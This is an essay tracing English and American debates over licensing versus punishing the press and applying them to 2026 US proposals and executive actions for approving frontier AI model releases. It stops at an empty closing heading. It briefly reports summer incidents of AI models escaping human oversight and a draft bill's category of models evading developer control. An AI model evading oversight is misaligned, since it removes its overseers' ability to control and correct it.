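Judges had long told libel juries to decide only the facts of a case, not whether the defendant was guilty in any wider sense. But in 1729 a London jury acquitted Richard Francklin, who published an opposition newspaper, the *Craftsman*. The politician William Pulteney celebrated with a ballad praising jurors as judges "of the facts and the laws". Parliament soon confirmed that the Crown could ask for a special jury, picked from wealthier men, in cases like Francklin's. In December 1731 a special jury convicted Francklin for criticising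 the Treaty of Seville. His sentence was a year in prison, a £100 fine and seven years of sureties.

The law's critics thought juries were the only protection publishers had left. In a 1764 tract reproduced in *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*, Joseph Towers wrote that if judges alone decided what was a libel, the English would have only as much liberty of the press as the King's Bench chose to grant. He warned that a corrupt ministry that influenced the judges could then punish any book it disliked. A New York jury had already protected a publisher in 1735, when it acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger even though he admitted publishing the words he was prosecuted for (*Seditious Libel*).

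The English rule came under much greater strain when the Crown prosecuted other printers of the Junius letter for which Almon was convicted. Henry Sampson Woodfall had printed it first, in his *Public Advertiser* in December 1769. At his trial in June 1770, Mansfield told the jurors to decide only whether Woodfall had published the letter and whether the Crown had interpreted it correctly. After many hours they found him "guilty of printing and publishing only". The court could not tell what "only" meant and ordered a new trial, which collapsed because the Crown could no longer produce the original newspaper. In July, within a couple of months of Almon's conviction, another jury acquitted John Miller, who had reprinted the same letter.

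Mansfield restated the rule in 1784. William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph in Wales, had republished a dialogue by his brother-in-law, William Jones, in favour of parliamentary reform. The government did not want to prosecute, so a local landowner, Thomas Fitzmaurice, brought the case. The jury at Shrewsbury found Shipley guilty of publishing the dialogue but said it had not decided whether the dialogue was a libel. Shipley's barrister, Thomas Erskine, asked for a new trial, arguing that the judge had wrongly kept that question from the jury.

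Mansfield refused. He defined the liberty of the press as printing without a licence, "subject to the consequences of law", much as Blackstone had in defending these punishments. He argued that jurors did not know the law and had no guide but "their affections and wishes". If twelve of them could decide each case as they liked, no lawyer could tell a client in advance whether a paper was punishable. Publishers had no licenser to consult, so they needed to know what the law allowed. They could not learn this from Mansfield's system, because almost any criticism could lower the public's opinion of ministers and most of it went unpunished. The politician and lawyer Alexander Wedderburn had argued in 1770 that whether a paper counted as a libel depended entirely on popular opinion, so a jury was the right body to judge it.

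Mansfield also claimed that judges had followed his rule uniformly since the Revolution. Holt's charge in Tutchin's case counts against this claim, because Holt had asked the jury to consider what effect the words would have on readers. In the end, Shipley received no sentence.

The politician Charles James Fox got the Libel Act passed in 1792. It let the jury decide the whole case and barred the judge from telling it to convict merely because the defendant had published the paper with the meaning alleged. The judge could still give his opinion. At Burdett's trial in 1820, the judge told jurors that he thought Burdett's letter was a libel if Burdett had the intent the Crown alleged, but that they could reject his view. He later denied that the Act had made libel a question of fact, saying it had only stopped judges from putting the question in the old narrow way.

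### How many people were prosecuted, and did it work?

Nobody has a complete count of prosecutions for the century after 1695. According to Erskine May, the Attorney General told the Commons in 1791 that there had been seventy prosecutions for libel in the past thirty-one years and about fifty convictions. That is a little over two prosecutions a year, and by 1718 the book trade was already producing more than two thousand titles a year. The Crown won about seven in ten of the cases it brought, but it was very unlikely to prosecute anyone over a given book.

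The 1790s are hard to reconcile with Goff's claim that Fox's Act effectively ended government prosecutions for seditious libel. Ministers feared that the French Revolution would spread, and in May 1792, while the bill was still before the Lords, a royal proclamation instructed magistrates to hunt down seditious writings. A loyalist association pressed for more cases, and prosecutions reached record levels. That December a jury convicted Thomas Paine, who had left for France three months earlier, for the second part of *Rights of Man*. Still, the historian Clive Emsley has counted fewer than two hundred prosecutions for sedition in the whole decade, which radicals often described as a reign of terror.

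Philip Harling's *The Law of Libel and the Limits of Repression, 1790–1832* (2001) argues that libel law was a formidable threat to radical writers and booksellers. Charges could remain pending indefinitely, and defendants had to pay their own legal bills and face hostile judges and packed juries. Yet Harling also finds that a great deal of arguably seditious writing still circulated, and that officials all but abandoned the law because it was too unreliable.

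Fox's Act was only one of several reasons why prosecution was unreliable. Courts insisted on exact wording, and Thomas Spence went free in 1793 because the indictment misquoted the copy of *Rights of Man* he had sold. Writers also turned to allegory, which forced the prosecutor to spell out the insult himself. Daniel Isaac Eaton was tried for publishing a fable about a gamecock. His lawyer said that the bird could be any tyrant and that the Crown itself had chosen to see George III in it. The jury acquitted Eaton in February 1794. Spence then printed mock "examples of safe printing" so that others could copy the method.

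Trials also publicized the books being prosecuted. Reports of them sold well, and a prosecutor at one of Eaton's trials in 1793 complained that a libel read out in court gained a second circulation. Ministers had been content to let Paine leave the country before his trial, partly to avoid giving him a platform. Robertson thinks a failed private prosecution over a book by Matthew Tindal early in the eighteenth century may have increased its sales. According to Phillips's *Politics of Libel*, the bookseller James Ridgway published Erskine's speeches in 1813 so that members of the public, as potential jurors, could study them.

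In 1817 juries acquitted the satirist William Hone three times and also cleared the journalist Thomas Wooler. *Censorship and trials* (Gardner, 2023) suggests that these verdicts freed the press from similar prosecutions. Burdett's conviction three years later shows that this claim is too strong, though he was an MP who had signed his own letter, not a newspaper printer.

The law seems to have been best at deterring people with a shop and some capital, who could lose both before a jury heard the case. It was bad at deterring people who wanted a trial, and Wilkes and Hone came out of theirs more influential than before. Its chilling effect, the lawful writing that people gave up out of fear, is much harder to judge. A low number of prosecutions could mean that ministers were tolerant or that printers had learned to be careful, and rejected manuscripts left few traces. The spread of irony is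 some evidence that writers feared punishment but published their criticism anyway.

### Taxing newspapers and licensing plays

Parliament also made newspapers more expensive. The Stamp Act of 1712 taxed each copy by size, added a duty on advertisements, and required papers printed in London to register at the Stamp Office. Most papers survived, though the *Observator* and the *Medley* closed. Goff explains that weekly papers soon got round the Act by printing on a sheet and a half, which let them claim to be pamphlets. Pamphlets were taxed three shillings for a whole print run instead of a penny for each copy. Parliament closed the loophole in 1725. The weeklies shrank and raised their prices, but none went out of business as a result.

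Registration also helped prosecutors. When the Crown charged the newspaper owner Edward Topham with libelling a dead nobleman, it used the bond he had given the Stamp Office for his advertising duties to show that he was the publisher. English Reports' *The King against E. Topham* (1791) records that the judges rejected the charge on other grounds, ruling that a libel on the dead was criminal only if the publisher meant to bring contempt on the family and provoke a breach of the peace.

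Prior restraint continued in the theatre. In 1737 Robert Walpole's government, angered by the satires of Henry Fielding and others, passed an Act that required managers to send every new play to the Lord Chamberlain, a senior official of the royal household, at least fourteen days before its performance. He could ban it without giving reasons. Lord Chesterfield opposed the bill in the Lords with an argument similar to Locke's, that playwrights who broke the law should be tried like everyone else, "by God and their country".

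The two systems then operated at the same time, sometimes on the same text. In 1739 the Lord Chamberlain banned Henry Brooke's *Gustavus Vasa*, a tragedy about a Swedish rebellion whose villain rather resembled Walpole. Brooke had it printed and sold it to subscribers, which required no one's permission. Parliament abolished theatre licensing in 1968.

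## What did Blackstone mean by liberty of the press, and who disagreed?

William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press while explaining why the government could punish people for what they published. The definition ends his account of criminal libel in the fourth volume of the *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, published in 1769. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reprints the passage. Blackstone had lectured on English law at Oxford and was a member of Parliament when the volume appeared. American colonists read the *Commentaries* widely, although some disliked its Tory outlook, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone*.

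Blackstone defined a libel as a malicious defamation of any person, "and especially a magistrate", that might provoke the victim to revenge or expose him to public hatred. An abusive private letter counted, because showing the words to one person was publication. Truth was no defence to a criminal charge because, he argued, the law punished the provocation, not the falsehood. But a victim who sued for damages over a true accusation deserved no compensation, he reasoned, because he had suffered no private injury.

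Blackstone then wrote that the liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". It did not include freedom from punishment for criminal matter after publication. Every free man could publish whatever opinions he pleased, but if he published something "improper, mischievous, or illegal", he had to "take the consequence of his own temerity". "Improper" and "mischievous" are much looser terms than "illegal", so a writer could not be sure of escaping punishment just by avoiding what he knew to be a crime.

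Blackstone's rule only stops a government from making people ask permission before they print. The government may still fine or imprison them afterwards, even for a true report about a minister. Burdett's conviction in 1820 was consistent with this definition. The definition also did not cover the stage, where the Lord Chamberlain still licensed plays. Bhagwat (2016), in *Posner, Blackstone, and Prior Restraints on Speech*, points out that Blackstone defined liberty of the press, not liberty of speech.

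### Blackstone's reasons

Blackstone objected that licensing subjects "all freedom of sentiment to the prejudices of one man" and makes that man the infallible judge of every disputed point in learning, religion and government. He accepted punishment after publication because it followed "a fair and impartial trial". This reasoning applies to AI only if the person approving a model would be ruling on disputed opinions. It would not apply to an official who checked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the same power also let him object to the model's politics.

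Blackstone also denied that punishment interfered with thought. People could believe what they liked, and the crime was spreading it. He borrowed a comparison from Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*: a man may keep poisons in his closet but may not sell them as cordials. The comparison is awkward for an opponent of licensing, because from 1868 Parliament allowed only registered chemists to sell the poisons it listed.

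Blackstone's last argument was about deterrence. He thought the only plausible case for licensing was that it prevented daily abuse of the press. That case would lose its force once timely prosecutions showed that nobody could misuse the press "without incurring a suitable punishment", whereas nobody could put it to any good use under an inspector. Both claims are exaggerated. Printers had published plenty of good books under the 1662 Act, and the Crown seldom prosecuted anyone for libel when Blackstone wrote. Still, he saw that his position depended on effective punishment. Anyone who applies this argument to AI has to assume that the law can find and adequately punish people who cause serious harm with a model, and that those people expect to be punished before they act.

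### Can punishment silence people as well as a licence can?

Five years before Blackstone's volume appeared, Joseph Towers noticed a weakness in the appeal to fair trials. In his tract, reprinted in *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*, he accepted that the press could be abused and that laws against sedition and libel should exist, but he called those laws "much too strong to be left to the arbitrary decision" of a Chief Justice. He argued that writing and printing are innocent in themselves, so a jury that finds only that a man printed a book has not found a crime. If judges alone then decided whether the book was criminal, a few officials were still ruling on disputed opinions, though after publication rather than before it.

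American critics went further after Congress passed the Sedition Act in July 1798. The Act set penalties of up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine for false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president, if the writer meant to bring them into disrepute. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, notes that the Act's defenders relied on the definition of press freedom as freedom from prior restraint. One defender, Henry Lee of Virginia, argued that the First Amendment protected only what English common law had protected, according to First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*. Lee added that a government with the power to punish resistance need not wait for it, and could prevent it by punishing published speech before it incited anyone.

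James Madison disagreed with Blackstone in his *Report on the Virginia Resolutions*, written for the Virginia legislature in January 1800. He argued that penalties on publications would have "a similar effect" to restraint before publication, and that it would "seem a mockery" to ban laws that prevented publication while allowing laws that punished it.

Madison also thought Blackstone's definition belonged to a different kind of government. The English feared the king and his ministers but trusted Parliament, which had unlimited power, so freedom from the king's licensers was all the freedom they could secure. Americans had limited their legislature as well as their executive, so Madison argued that their press had to be safe both from inspection before publication and from "the subsequent penalty of laws".

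The Sedition Act was milder than the English law in that it let defendants prove that what they had written was true. Madison did not think this helped much. He argued that proving even simple facts in court was troublesome, and that nobody could prove an opinion or an inference, which might be what the government wanted to punish. He also pointed out that two elections for the House of Representatives and one for the presidency would be held while the Act was in force.

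St George Tucker, a Virginia judge, made the same case in his 1803 American edition of *Blackstone's Commentaries*. He quoted the Swiss writer Jean-Louis De Lolme, who had searched for the law that established press freedom in England and concluded that the freedom rested only on the absence of a prohibition. Parliament could therefore take it away. Tucker thought Americans had deliberately chosen a firmer foundation by writing the freedom into their constitutions.

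Neither Tucker nor Madison wanted to abolish liability. Tucker insisted that state courts were open to anyone whose reputation was harmed by a false attack, "the farmer, and the man in authority" alike, and Madison would have left officials to the same remedy. Jack Miller Center's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions* adds that Madison never denied that the states could regulate the press. He was arguing largely about federal power, and his talk of mockery sounds broader than the position he needed to defend.

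If Madison was right that penalties can have a similar effect to a licence, his argument is a problem for proposals to regulate AI through liability instead of approval. It would apply if developers expected penalties so heavy or unpredictable that they held back models they could legally release. A small, rarely imposed fine would not have that effect.

### Did Blackstone report the law or change it?

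For most of the twentieth century, scholars thought Blackstone had summarised an old and accepted rule. The historian Leonard Levy made the best-known modern case for this view in *Emergence of a Free Press* (1985). He argued that nobody in America had defined press freedom differently before 1798, so the people who wrote the First Amendment must have left the crime of seditious libel in place.

Wendell Bird, a lawyer and historian, argues in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech* (2020) that the common law had no definition of press freedom when Blackstone wrote. According to Bird, Blackstone picked the narrowest meaning he could find in seventy-five years of public discussion and presented it as ancient law. Mansfield adopted a very similar definition from the bench in 1770. Bird argues that both men were reacting against a broader view that had become dominant outside Parliament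 and the courts by the mid-1760s, that people had a right to criticise the government without being punished for it.

For *Liberties of Press and Speech*, Bird (2016) examined ten times as many English books and tracts as Levy had cited, along with newspaper essays that Levy had not considered. The reformer James Burgh wrote that every free subject had a right to speak and write about public affairs. A writer using the name "Junius Wilkes" said that arrests and prosecutions for seditious libel "annihilated and ruined" the liberty of the press. Bird also points out that the American Seventh Amendment, on civil juries, refers expressly to "the rules of the common law" but the First Amendment does not, which suggests that the First Amendment's drafters did not mean to import the English limits on the press.

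Bird's evidence is enough to refute Levy's claim that no other definition existed. It is less certain that most people held the broad view. Bird's broad camp includes both writers who wanted only fairer trials, with truth as a defence, and those who rejected the crime of seditious libel altogether, although he discusses the two groups separately. People who published tracts on press freedom were also more likely than others to favour it. The idea of printing freely and answering for it afterwards predates Blackstone, since Locke had proposed much the same thing in the 1690s. Bird accepts that Blackstone took his definition from public discussion, but objects that he passed it off as established law.

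Campbell, in *Natural Rights and the First Amendment* (2017), takes a position between the two. He finds that Americans of the founding period thought of speech and press as broad natural rights, but ones the government could restrict for the public good. "Liberty of the press" often also had a narrower and firmer legal meaning, the rule against licensing. This account fits the evidence better than a single definition does because it explains how the same generation could use the phrase in both senses.

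Scholars also disagree about American opinion after 1800. Schafer examined twelve nineteenth-century legal treatises and concluded that their authors did not adopt Blackstone's view, but Bird counts Joseph Story and James Kent, two of the century's most eminent legal writers, among its supporters.

All these scholars agree that press freedom ruled out licensing, though they disagree about what the government could do after publication. A modern writer can therefore cite eighteenth-century opinion against licensing with some confidence, but cannot assume that people of the time were content with the punishments Blackstone's definition allowed.

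### Why should the timing matter?

In the twentieth century the US Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment also limits punishment after publication. American lawyers then had to explain why stopping publication in advance should still be considered worse. Thomas Emerson, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), answered by comparing how officials behave under the two systems.

Emerson concluded that officials will suppress more readily than they will punish, even on identical facts. A prosecutor has to spend money and staff time to punish a book, and may hesitate over the trouble a trial will cause the defendant, while a licenser can suppress the same book "by a simple stroke of the pen". The encyclopedia article *Prior Restraint and Censorship* likewise observes that officials who review everything before publication tend to suppress when in doubt. This argument applies to AI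 only if an official can refuse a model with little effort, without much resistance from the company or much blame if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

Emerson also thought the job gave censors a reason to censor more, because their careers depended on finding things to suppress. "The function of the censor is to censor", he wrote. Prosecutors have some of the same incentives, but they deal with many kinds of crime. Staff at an AI agency would have a similar incentive if they gained more from blocking models than from approving useful ones.

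He also objected to the breadth of licensing, which sends every harmless work through the same office as the few that might cause trouble. The more harmless models an AI approval rule covered, the more this objection would apply, so it would apply less to a rule for a handful of frontier models each year than to one that covered every developer.

Emerson's point about procedure is harder to apply to AI. A defendant in a criminal trial has a jury, a presumption of innocence and strict rules of evidence, while an applicant for a licence may have only the judgment of a minor official. But most proposals for AI liability involve civil lawsuits, in which a claimant does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. Emerson's comparison would hold only if those lawsuits protected developers much better than an approval process did.

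Emerson admitted that some publishers preferred licensing because they could find out what was allowed without risking prison. He thought the public lost by this, since fewer ideas would circulate and bold writers would have no chance to test the limits. Licensing was also easier to enforce, because publishing without a licence was itself an offence. Emerson saw this as a danger to free expression. A regulator worried about an AI catastrophe could see it as the main advantage, so easy enforcement is an argument against requiring approval for AI models only if releasing a model deserves the same protection as publishing an opinion. Emerson also accepted that ruthless punishment after publication could be worse than licensing, particularly in a repressive state.

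Alexander Bickel, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, said that punishment after publication chills speech, whereas prior restraint freezes it. The threat of punishment deters some people, but an effective ban stops everyone it covers until someone lifts it. Duncan (2008), on a law professor's blog, quotes a version of the argument in which delayed speech may have little effect once it is allowed. This is easy to believe of news before an election. For the argument to apply to AI, a delayed model would have to lose its value to the public in a similar way, and a company's loss of its lead over a competitor would not be enough.

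Duncan also makes the rule look less attractive by imagining a newspaper about to print false and scandalous charges against him. He asks whether he should be able to stop it or have to wait and sue once his reputation is gone. Bickel's phrase describes the speaker's loss very well but doesn't account for what the victim of a false story loses.

Vincent Blasi defended the distinction on different grounds in *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (Minnesota Law Review, 1981). One of his concerns was that anyone judging a work before publication must do so in the abstract, guessing how an audience will react. He also objected that requiring permission treats the spread of controversial ideas as a threat to society, when it should be a normal part of it. The first concern would apply to AI if the harm a model does after release showed much more about its dangers than earlier tests could. The second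 depends on whether releasing a powerful model is an ordinary activity that people should be free to carry on, or a hazardous one for which it is reasonable to require permission.

John Jeffries disagreed in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), arguing that the doctrine "no longer warrants use" as a separate category (quoted in Meyerson, *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota*, 2001). He objected that American courts had grouped injunctions, which are court orders forbidding a particular act, with systems that require everyone to apply for approval. An injunction usually names the person it binds and specifies what that person may not do, so it can leave other people freer than a vague criminal law would. His argument would help the case for restraining AI in advance if a court or agency could direct its order at an identified danger in a particular model, but it would not support a general approval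 requirement, which is much closer to the licensing that Jeffries also opposed.

Scordato (1989) wanted to keep the doctrine but limit it to literal restraints, such as physically seizing a book before anyone can read it. This has some logic, because most licensing laws also work by threatening punishment. A printer in 1670 could ignore the licenser, print his book and face the penalty later, just as a libeller could after 1695. An AI approval rule would be a restraint in Scordato's sense only if the government could physically keep the model from users, and not if it could only fine the company for releasing it without permission.

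In a passage Duncan quotes, Jeffries also argued that when someone reveals a state secret, almost all the harm comes from the first publication. Punishing the publisher may discourage the next person, but it cannot make the information secret again. The same reasoning would favour blocking an AI model before release if most of the harm came with its first release and withdrawing the model later could not reverse it.

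## Who now decides whether an AI model may be released?

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. By July the White House was influencing both decisions, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

Proposals to require approval before release date back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the company openly advocated licensing at the time. Interest in Washington then faded. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and his administration later opposed state laws on frontier models.

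### Mythos and the June order

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security changed their minds, in what *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls a "remarkable shift". Anthropic had given Mythos only to a handful of partners, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar group called Daybreak. At that stage the companies still chose the partners, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of a CNBC report.

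On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), explains the review the order created. Agencies had 60 days to devise a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The next step under the order would be a limited release to "trusted partners" chosen jointly by the company and the government.

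Every step is formally voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts. They also advise developers to obtain security clearances, because the test is secret and a company without cleared staff could not find out what standard its model had to meet.

The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stopped officials from reading the order as authority for licensing, but it left intact their powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

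### A recall and a staged release

On 12 June the department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then switched off both models for all its customers. The controls lasted until 30 June.

This episode was a recall, though people often cite it as the start of AI licensing in America. Anthropic had already released the models, and customers lost something they were using. A recall gives officials better evidence than a licenser has, because they can see what people have done with the product. But it comes too late to prevent any harm done in the meantime, which was Edmund Bohun's complaint about prosecuting books in the 1690s. In this recall, as under licensing, officials acted without first having to persuade a court.

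OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 while the controls were still in force. On 26 June, at the government's request, it began a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". The news site Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch, so the public waited at least 12 days longer than the partners.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls on Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI mentioned only a request in its statement, and nobody has produced evidence of an explicit threat. But OpenAI had just watched a rival lose two products, so it had an obvious reason to agree. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration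 might have done something similar.

CNBC reported that by mid-July the government was choosing which companies could have early access to new models. A White House official replied that it did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if the official did not count choosing the first customers as approval. But if a company wants to sell a model to everyone, allowing it to sell only to chosen customers is a partial refusal.

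### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The June order required a fuller framework for these reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials discussed the framework with technology companies at the White House on 4 August, and that the plan then was to exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the aim is to prevent irreversible releases, exempting open models makes sense only if they are well behind the most capable models.

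The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, whereas any printer could read the 1662 Act, though its wording was vague. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. The large companies had seen it. Developers of open models had mostly been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it published.

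On 29 September Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a separate safety accord. It is voluntary and carries no penalties (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026), and at first it set no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the White House task force on superintelligence on 3 December. By 31 December each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January 2027 each must also adopt standards for its internal controls and form an independent committee to review whether it is keeping its promises. Nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to monitor, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, 2026).

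None of these commitments gives anyone the power to stop a release. As of early December, an American company may lawfully release a frontier model without permission, unless the government uses export controls or a similar power against it. In practice, the leading companies consult the White House. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials have asked for a delay or a change, because companies have disclosed only some of the requests and the framework is secret.

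### What the bills in Congress would change

Three bills would replace this arrangement with a statute. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

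| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who may block | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government |
| On what standard | The model needs approval before release | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Secretary may block one that seems unacceptably dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
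| Sponsors | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing law. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also put the requirement in public law, which the administration has not done.

SAFE AI would go further by having government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release, so a developer could not avoid review by keeping a powerful model to itself. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would add liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties.

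In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. In the meantime, the government could halt a model in an emergency but would lack most of the testing system meant for deciding when to do so.

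The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. They took its core from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The July version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had extra tiers for developers that spent heavily on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

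A threshold set at a fixed number of operations lets a company check in advance whether the law applies to it. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The White House framework reportedly covers models that match or exceed the most advanced current ones. That standard rises as models improve, but a company may not know whether its model meets it until someone tests the model.

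None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. Bullock had called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought its sweeping override of state laws would do more harm than good. As late as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

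### Anthropic's narrower power

Anthropic has also lobbied for a power to block models, but a much narrower one. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

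Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its models. The labs could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

Anthropic says the bill follows proposals it has made publicly since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than now. He may well be right about the second point. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* points out that Commerce would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model, and would have to meet a demanding test to do so. Anthropic had good reason to want such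 a test, whatever its effect on safety, because it had lost two models to an unexplained order in June.

A court that read the word "imminent" strictly would let the government act only once someone had begun to misuse a model. But a model that made it much easier to design a pathogen might be very dangerous even if no one could show that an attack was close.

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training as well as release. He opposes a general pause, but he called for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

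### Would drug approval work for AI?

A licensing requirement and a power to block differ most when officials do nothing. A company that needs a licence normally cannot release its model until officials grant one, while a company can go ahead if the government merely has the power to block the release.

American drug law moved in stages from action after sale to approval before it. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had not tested for toxicity, killed more than a hundred people. The FDA had no power to seize a drug for being unsafe, and could act only because the label wrongly called the product an elixir. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. It wasn't until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused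 severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, that Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug and manufacturers to prove that it worked. The 30-day review in the June order resembles the 1938 law more than the modern one, except that companies may decline the review.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a government sets the minimum experiments a product must undergo and grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results. They conclude that this system would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically.

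Part of the difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a fixed substance at a stated dose, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers may retrain it or connect it to other software. If officials approve one version, each update may need a new application, but if they approve a whole family of models, they approve some that nobody has tested. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that many companies may be involved between training a model and using it, so it is not obvious who should apply.

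They see a deeper problem in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. Researchers can count deaths and side effects in a sample of patients during a drug trial, but they cannot run a trial to find out how often a model helps to cause a pandemic.

Carpenter and Ezell add that the risks of AI may spread from one person or system to others, whereas a drug mostly endangers the people who take it. This makes testing harder, because a trial limited to a model's users would miss many of the people harmed. But it also strengthens the case for some control in advance, because someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack had no chance to refuse the risk, as a patient can after reading a drug's leaflet.

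They still expect better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of these obstacles to approval. Phased trials may be the easiest part of drug regulation to copy. Drug companies give a new medicine to a few people before they give it to many, and the limited releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6 followed roughly that pattern. But a staged release produces evidence about safety only if someone studies what the first users do with the model and has the authority to stop the next stage.

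### The case for approval

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make a general case for licensing in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that regulators have relied too heavily on acting after harm occurs, and that the people harmed have often had little or no recourse. Under their scheme, a developer would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory and correctable before deploying it. At present, someone who objects to a system usually has to show that it is harmful.

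Shifting the burden of proof makes sense because the developer knows far more about its model than regulators or victims do. Maloy made the same argument for SAFE AI when she said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. But Malgieri and Pasquale's list is much broader than the catastrophes Anthropic has in mind. An official judging whether a system is fair has more room for personal opinion than one testing whether it can break into a power station.

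Supporters now also point to recent events. In September, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They cited that summer's incidents of models escaping human oversight and complained that companies had not been fully open about them. They wanted government standards and compulsory independent testing before deployment, because companies decide what to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

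The Center for American Progress supports legislation for a different reason. It thinks the United States already has licensing that no law limits. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. People who oppose requiring approval before release could accept this argument if they believed some president would block models anyway.

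### The case against

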